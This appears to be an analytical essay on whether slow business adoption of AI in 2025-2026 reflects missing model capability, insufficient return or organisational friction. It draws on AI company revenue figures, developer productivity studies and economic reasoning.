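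### What AI companies pay to teach their models

AI companies' spending on training is also evidence about what their models can do. In the December 2025 essay, Patel pointed out that these companies pay other firms to build practice environments that teach models particular office skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. People don't have to practice every program they might use before they start work. Patel argued that teaching models these skills in advance is pointless if they will soon learn on the job as people do, and that AGI is not close if they won't.

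This is a clever use of revealed preference, because the companies that chose to train the models on Excel know far more about the models than a food wholesaler does. At a minimum, their choice shows that the models were not already good enough at Excel, or the companies would have had no reason to pay for the training.

Amodei answered in the February interview that the companies are not trying to cover every skill. He compared the practice environments with the text used to train early language models. Models trained on narrow collections of text handled unfamiliar text badly, but later models began to generalise once researchers trained them on a broad sample of the internet. He expects that practice on many kinds of task will likewise let models eventually handle tasks they never practised.

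The spending is also consistent with on-the-job learning arriving fairly soon. Suppose a company spends $5 million to teach a model Excel, and the skill brings in $20 million a year. The company would recover its money in three months, so the spending would make sense even if it expected a model that could teach itself Excel within a year. Patel's observation is good evidence about what models lacked in 2025, but we can infer little from it about how long the gap will last.

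One could test Amodei's answer by giving models unfamiliar software. Epoch ran a somewhat similar test with Slay the Spire, a strategy game that requires planning ahead and clicking on the right things on a screen. The original is nearly ten years old, so models may have been trained on a lot of text about it. The sequel came out only in 2026, and GPT-6 Astra still won 35% of its games at the hardest setting, compared with about 95% for the best human players. The sequel resembles the original, so this is a weak test, but it suggests that the model's skill extends beyond what it learned from text about the first game.

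### New firms

A start-up has no old software, old habits or staff who fear for their jobs. If established firms are merely slow to adopt AI, start-ups built around it should already be undercutting them, as *Lab vs. Life* suggested they might.

Starting a firm has become easier. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell people who sell equipment to local governments about upcoming park and water projects before the bidding opened. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments, produced the first issues, and drew up prices and a marketing plan.

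One request produced a lot of work, much of which would have been too tedious for a person to do with no assurance of a return. But Mollick's example covers only the launch, and a business also needs customers who pay and renew. The business in the example also doesn't undercut any particular competitor. The friction explanation would have stronger support if firms built around AI had taken bookkeeping or insurance clients from established competitors by charging much less, and were still in business a few years later.

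Even if such firms exist, competition may take years to drive out the laggards. Plants that make the same product can differ twofold in productivity. In *What Determines Productivity?* (2011), a review of the research, Chad Syverson found that these gaps last. Typically, 60% to 80% of a plant's lead or shortfall carries over to the next year. At 70%, a plant that is 20% less productive than its rivals is still about 7% behind three years later.

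Competition does work, in that weak plants are more likely to close, but many survive long enough that it is unremarkable for them to operate alongside stronger ones for a few years. This is partly because customers can be slow to switch. Suppose a new insurance broker uses AI to cut its costs by 9% and passes on the saving. If one in ten of an older broker's clients compares prices each year, and all of those clients switch, the older broker still has 73% of its business after three years, and its owner might not notice why the rest left.

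A new broker that could replace nearly all its staff with AI would be a much greater threat. If it charged half the usual price, far more clients would shop around. If three in ten left each year, the old broker would have 34% of its business after three years. Established brokers have not obviously lost clients this quickly, which is weak evidence against the existence of AI that saves a modest amount, and stronger evidence against the claim that AI able to run most of an office has been on sale for several years.

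## Can a missing capability be told apart from a slow organisation?

A survey taken at one moment can't show whether firms make little use of AI because the models are weak or because the firms are slow. Changes over time are more informative, because AI companies release better models on known dates, while a large company's lawyers, budgets and habits change little in a few months. A sudden rise in use therefore suggests that the technology changed. Anthropic's revenue rose about ninefold in the first ten months of 2026, which makes that year a good test.

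### What each explanation predicts

If the capability was missing, firms that tried an older model should have dropped it, or kept it only for the few tasks it did well. Use should then jump when a more capable model appears. Joel Jensen's clothing shop, where AI could handle customer service only once newer models came out, fits this pattern. Training staff should make little difference, because it doesn't give the model the missing capability.

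If friction is the cause, use should rise steadily as firms get through their reviews, whatever the AI companies release. It should also respond to changes inside the firm, such as training, bonuses or a reorganisation. For example, some football makers in Sialkot adopted a die once their workers could earn a bonus from it, although the die itself had not changed.

If the return is too small, use should rise when prices fall or when somebody sells a ready-made connection to the firm's software. It should also rise when a better model's output needs less checking, so a jump in use after a new release doesn't show whether the return was too small or the capability was missing.

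| Event | Missing capability | Insufficient return | Friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better model comes out | Use jumps | Use rises if the model needs less checking | Little change |
| Prices fall | Little change | Use rises | Little change |
| The firm trains staff or rewards use | Little change | Little change | Use rises |

Suppose a new model makes AI worth using at 50 firms where it wasn't before. Without organisational friction, all 50 would start immediately. If only 3% of the remaining firms get through their approvals each month, one or two will start in the first month and about 15 will have started after a year. An observer who expected a jump might conclude that the new model had changed nothing, even though no firm would have started without it. The date when use begins to rise is therefore evidence about capability, and the speed of the rise is evidence about friction.

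### AI companies' revenue in 2026

Many programmers noticed a sudden improvement in November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released a new version of GPT-5. Simon Willison (2026) wrote that a small improvement had carried the models "across an invisible capability line", letting them solve many coding problems that were much harder. In *November Inflection*, Fowler (2026) thinks Opus 4.5 mattered most, when combined with Claude Code. These are impressions, but Willison published his on 4 January, before most of the rise in Anthropic's sales, so he wasn't trying to explain that rise after the fact.

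The table below shows Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The figures up to May come from company announcements that Willison (2026) collected in a post that month. The July figure comes from Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches technology companies, and the last two come from Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (2026). Anthropic says its revenue grew more than tenfold in each of the three previous years, so the right-hand column shows what tenfold annual growth would have produced from the end of 2025. For May and July, that column assumes a mid-month date.

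| Date | Run-rate revenue | At tenfold annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | About $9 billion | $9 billion |
| 12 February 2026 | $14 billion | $12 billion |
| 6 April | Over $30 billion | $16 billion |
| May | Over $47 billion | $21 billion |
| July | $65 billion | $31 billion |
| 30 September | About $71 billion | $50 billion |
| 31 October | About $81 billion | $61 billion |

Anthropic had been growing fast for years, so fast growth alone would not show that anything changed in November. But its run-rate grew by about 46% a month from December 2025 until early April, up from about 15% a month between August and December. By May it was more than twice what the old trend would have given.

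Run-rate figures can exaggerate revenue. Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding a month of subscription fees multiplied by 12, so one busy month inflates the result. Recognised revenue, the amount that accounting rules let a company count for a period, is a safer measure. Anthropic reported it in its S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public. Recognised revenue was $4.6 billion in all of 2025, then $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $17.0 billion in the first three quarters of 2026. The rise was therefore real, though quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%.

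Anthropic's run-rate grew fastest between February and April, three to five months after Opus 4.5 came out. That delay is about what one would expect if firms needed time for approvals and training. Anthropic also released other models and products in those months, so Opus 4.5 can't account for all of the growth.

OpenAI's sales also rose and stalled with its releases. Its annualised revenue was on course for $20 billion at the end of 2025 and was close to $50 billion by the end of September 2026. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reports that sales surged after the company launched GPT-6 that month, but annualised revenue was still $50 billion in late November. People familiar with the matter blamed the stall largely on a weak reception for GPT-6.2. A change in how quickly customers' purchasing departments work is unlikely to explain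 both the surge and the stall that followed.

Some of these movements reflect customers switching between suppliers. Many companies use both Claude and GPT, and Sacra reports that they move work to whichever model currently does it best. One AI company can therefore gain revenue at the other's expense even if nobody's total use of AI changes. But switching can't account for the $38 billion rise in Anthropic's run-rate between the end of 2025 and May, because OpenAI's entire run-rate was about $20 billion at the start of the year, and it grew too.

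Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter mainly to users preferring OpenAI's models, and also mentions claims of a seasonal dip. He expected the newer Claude Opus 5.5 to bring a recovery. Anthropic then reported that its run-rate rose by $10 billion in October, which fits his explanation, but one month is weak evidence.

Customers move to new models quickly. More than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. This suggests that firms rarely have to repeat the whole integration to get a better model, which weakens the case for waiting. The figure doesn't show that new models caused more use, since a customer might do the same work with each new version.

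### Other explanations for the surge

Large companies can take many months to sign a contract, so Anthropic's revenue in spring 2026 might have come from sales efforts in 2025, but the company's own forecasts count against this. In October 2025 it was aiming for a run-rate of $20 billion in 2026, or $26 billion in the best case, according to a Reuters report in Liberal.gr's *Η Anthropic στοχεύει σχεδόν να τριπλασιάσει τα ετήσια έσοδά της το 2026* (2025). Its run-rate passed $26 billion by early April. The company already knew which contracts its salespeople were negotiating and how long such customers usually took, and its target of $9 billion for the end of 2025 proved accurate, so something its sales staff had not foreseen probably changed after October.

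Better products are harder to rule out as an explanation. Claude Code had been on sale since February 2025, so it wasn't new in November, but Anthropic kept improving it and added other applications. Among customers worth at least $100,000 a year, the share using both its developer platform and one of its own applications rose from about 30% in late 2025 to over 50% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

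Anthropic also states in its S-1 that the top 5% of enterprise customers using Claude Code spend about twenty times as much as a typical enterprise customer without it, as IT之家's *Anthropic 招股书披露生态打法* (2026) reports. This compares the biggest spenders in one group with ordinary customers in the other, so it is a poor measure of Claude Code's effect. Claude Code's usefulness probably depended on both the model and the product built around it. An agent that can run programs and edit files is of little use if its model keeps losing track of the task.

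Prices could also explain part of the surge. Anthropic charged two thirds less per token for Opus 4.5 than for the previous Opus model, which may have made AI worthwhile for firms that had been close to adopting it. Usage does rise when prices fall. An analyst interviewed by Lauricella in *How Anthropic makes money* said that in July 2026, average prices on Vercel, a platform for software developers, fell by 13.6%, while token volume rose by 59% and spending rose by 37%.

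Cheap models were available well before November 2025, but many buyers still pay extra for better ones. Free-to-download models processed more than half of the text on Vercel in August 2026, yet Anthropic received nearly two thirds of the money spent there. So a price cut on a good model is plausibly part of the explanation, and insufficient return remains a serious alternative explanation to missing capability.

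Anthropic's revenue growth extends beyond a few large buyers. Its five largest customers provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but the rest provided about $25 billion, more than five times its revenue from all customers in 2025. The number of customers worth at least $100,000 a year also rose from about 1,500 to 11,900 in nine months, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

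Existing customers account for much of Anthropic's revenue growth. The company reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers who spent $100 a year earlier now spend about $900 (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, 2026). These firms already had contracts, so the wait for a first contract can't have held back their spending. But they may have taken a year to extend Claude from one team to the rest of the company, which would be another, longer delay.

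Anthropic's employees provide a cleaner test because they had access to Claude all along. The value of their usage at customer prices increased more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. In April it overtook the company's monthly spending on staff, excluding pay in shares. Better models can explain an increase of that size in a way that legal reviews and sceptical managers can't, though Anthropic may also have given its staff more computing power.

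Anthropic acts as if customers need more than better models. It has committed an initial $100 million to training and supporting the consultants who install Claude for other companies, and it set up a venture with the investment firm Blackstone and others that sends engineers into client firms to build custom tools. It would have little reason to pay for this if customers could easily do the work themselves. This evidence suggests that better models started the surge but the cost of installing them slowed it.

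### AI revenue and knowledge workers' wages

Patel compares AI companies' revenue with the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers earn each year, and has put the gap at a factor of about 10,000. The $50 trillion that Patel cited to Amodei covers workers in general. Knowledge workers earn only part of that, so $20 trillion to $50 trillion is a generous range for checking the claim.

| | End of 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
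|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's run-rate | $9 billion | $81 billion |
| OpenAI's run-rate | $20 billion | $50 billion |
| Both companies | $29 billion | $131 billion |
| $20 trillion in wages ÷ revenue | 690 | 153 |
| $50 trillion in wages ÷ revenue | 1,724 | 382 |

The gap was about three orders of magnitude when Patel wrote the December essay, and it is now between two and three. It reaches four only if one compares the full $50 trillion with what Anthropic alone earned in 2025. The true gap is somewhat smaller than the table shows, because Google, Microsoft and others sell AI too. According to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*, OpenAI's figure excludes sales through cloud companies such as Microsoft, while Anthropic's includes them.

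A factor of 153 is still large, but AI companies would not earn as much as the workers even if AI did all the work. The insurance broker in the earlier example would pay $3,000 a year for a model to write summaries that cost $60,000 in staff time, or 5% of the wages. If all knowledge work were like that, AI companies would earn between $1 trillion and $2.5 trillion for doing all of it. They currently earn about an eighth of the lower figure and a nineteenth of the higher. The gap that matters for Patel's argument is therefore closer to one order of magnitude than to four.

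Revenue understates what AI is worth to its users because competition pushes prices down towards the cost of running the models. The broker would gladly have paid more than $3,000. Economists call the difference between what a buyer would pay and the actual price consumer surplus, and it can grow while revenue shrinks. The investment research company Morningstar estimates that the price of processing a given amount of text at a given level of performance has fallen by 97% since the end of 2024, so a firm doing the same work with AI would now pay three cents for every dollar it paid then. Many people also use ChatGPT for free, which adds nothing to subscription revenue however much it helps them.

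One can use AI revenue to estimate how much work AI has replaced, but the resulting range is too wide to be much use. Stevens found that businesses spent between $0.03 and $0.30 more on AI for each dollar they stopped spending on freelancers. At those rates, $131 billion of AI revenue would correspond to between $0.4 trillion and $4.4 trillion of human work, or between 1% and 22% of knowledge workers' wages. The estimate also assumes that all AI spending replaces paid work, but some goes on things nobody would have paid a person to do, and some is wasted.

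Patel's comparison supports the claim that AI is not yet doing most knowledge work, which hardly anyone disputes, but it can't show why. The rise from $29 billion to $131 billion in less than a year is more informative than the size of the remaining gap, because a purely organisational delay would be unlikely to end at thousands of companies in the same few months.

### Programming and other work in the same firm

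A company's programmers and accountants work under the same chief executive and usually need approval from the same lawyers, so comparing the two departments holds much of the company's inertia constant. If the programmers use AI heavily and the accountants hardly use it, the company's general slowness can't explain the difference.

Programmers took up agents with little encouragement. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code as a side project, recalled that Amodei asked whether he was forcing Anthropic's engineers to use it. Cherny had only given them access, according to Ghaffary's *Surprise coding breakthrough that made Anthropic into an AI juggernaut*. By February 2026, Claude Code users averaged 20 hours a week with it, about half a normal working week. Across all American workers, AI assists with about one working hour in sixteen, but that figure includes people who don't use AI, so the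 comparison exaggerates the difference.

Giving everyone access does not remove all the differences between jobs. Deloitte, a consulting and accounting firm, has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. If access were the main obstacle, its tax advisers should soon use AI about as much as its programmers. If they still used it much less after a year, something about their work would have to be the reason. Several things could be:

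- *Written context.* An agent can read most of what it needs in the code, whereas much of what an accountant knows about a client is tacit.
- *Testable output.* An agent can run a program, see that it fails and try again without asking anyone. Somebody has to read a letter to a client to know whether it is any good.
- *Choice of tools.* Many developers can install what they like in a few minutes. An accountant usually can't connect a new program to the company's ledger without permission.
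- *Investment by AI companies.* They have put a lot of effort into training models to program and building products for programmers.
- *Attitude.* Programmers tend to try new technology sooner than other professions do.

Programming has written context and testable output, which help to explain why AI is better at it, or why AI's output takes less work to check. Low use elsewhere could therefore still reflect missing capability or insufficient return. But differences in choice of tools and attitude would leave accountants behind programmers even if the model were equally good at both jobs. Comparing departments within a firm thus controls only for the friction they all share.

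A stricter test would compare different tasks done by the same people. OpenAI's researchers have the same employer, access and enthusiasm whatever they work on. Their agents still succeed far more often at some research tasks than at others, so the difference must lie in the tasks and the model.

Some evidence for friction also comes from outside programming. The accounting firm PwC says it used Claude to cut an insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days. If that is typical of what a determined firm can achieve, most insurers are leaving a lot of useful capability unused. But PwC sells this kind of project to clients, so it has a strong incentive to publicise its best example.

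### Does heavy use prove value?

Like low use, heavy use may be weak evidence about whether a technology works. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR randomly decided whether sixteen experienced developers could use AI on each of 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. The developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

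An adoption survey would have counted all these developers as satisfied users. They were working on large projects they already understood, where they had the least to learn from AI, so the result doesn't apply to programmers in general. But it does show that people can use a tool every day, like it and be wrong about whether it saves them time.

METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less, but both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. Many developers also refused to submit tasks they might have to do without AI. This probably removed the tasks where AI helped most, so METR thinks the true benefit was larger. The refusals are a form of revealed preference, but the developers in the first trial would also have chosen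 AI, even though it was slowing them down.

In the February interview, Patel put the 2025 result to Amodei and asked where all the new software was. Amodei replied that Anthropic was under too much commercial pressure to deceive itself about productivity. He estimated that coding models made the company about 15% to 20% faster overall, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. That is a modest gain for a company where, by his account, AI was already writing 90% of the code.

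The contrast between activity and results appears in larger studies too. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests, or proposed changes to the code, did double per developer, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is some evidence for friction, since the order seems to have increased use. But developers can meet a target by splitting one change into two, and a change that works may not be worth making.

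Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to a September 2026 article by MIT Sloan. Downloads did not rise to match. We would expect such a gap if coding were only part of the work. Suppose a release used to take ten weeks, including 3.6 weeks of coding. If AI lets programmers code 2.8 times as fast, the coding takes 1.3 weeks, the other work still takes 6.4, and the whole release takes 7.7. The team can then publish 30% more releases a year.

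This arithmetic suggests that models can be very good at coding while the firm's productivity rises much less than its coding output. Anthropic's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that doesn't mean the company was 45 times as productive. If people still have to decide what to build and check the result, their time limits the gain. Better models might eventually do that work too, so the limit could exist because current models aren't capable enough at the rest of the job.

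What firms pay for AI is better evidence of its value than how much they use it, but it isn't perfect. An AI consultant told Axios that one client had spent half a billion dollars in a single month after failing to limit its employees' use of Claude. In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, 40% reported that AI had cut costs by less than 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Bain took this as a sign that the value had not arrived, but a saving of "less than 10%" could be nothing or very profitable. If a company with annual costs of $100 million cut them by 5%, it would save $5 million a year, possibly many times what it paid for AI.

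Companies that find AI useless can usually stop paying quickly. Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that usage fees made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many of its customers can cut their spending at any time. Axios reported the complaints about AI bills in early June, yet Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the following quarter. Most of these customers evidently believed that Claude was worth the money, although METR's developers had also believed, wrongly, that AI was saving them time.
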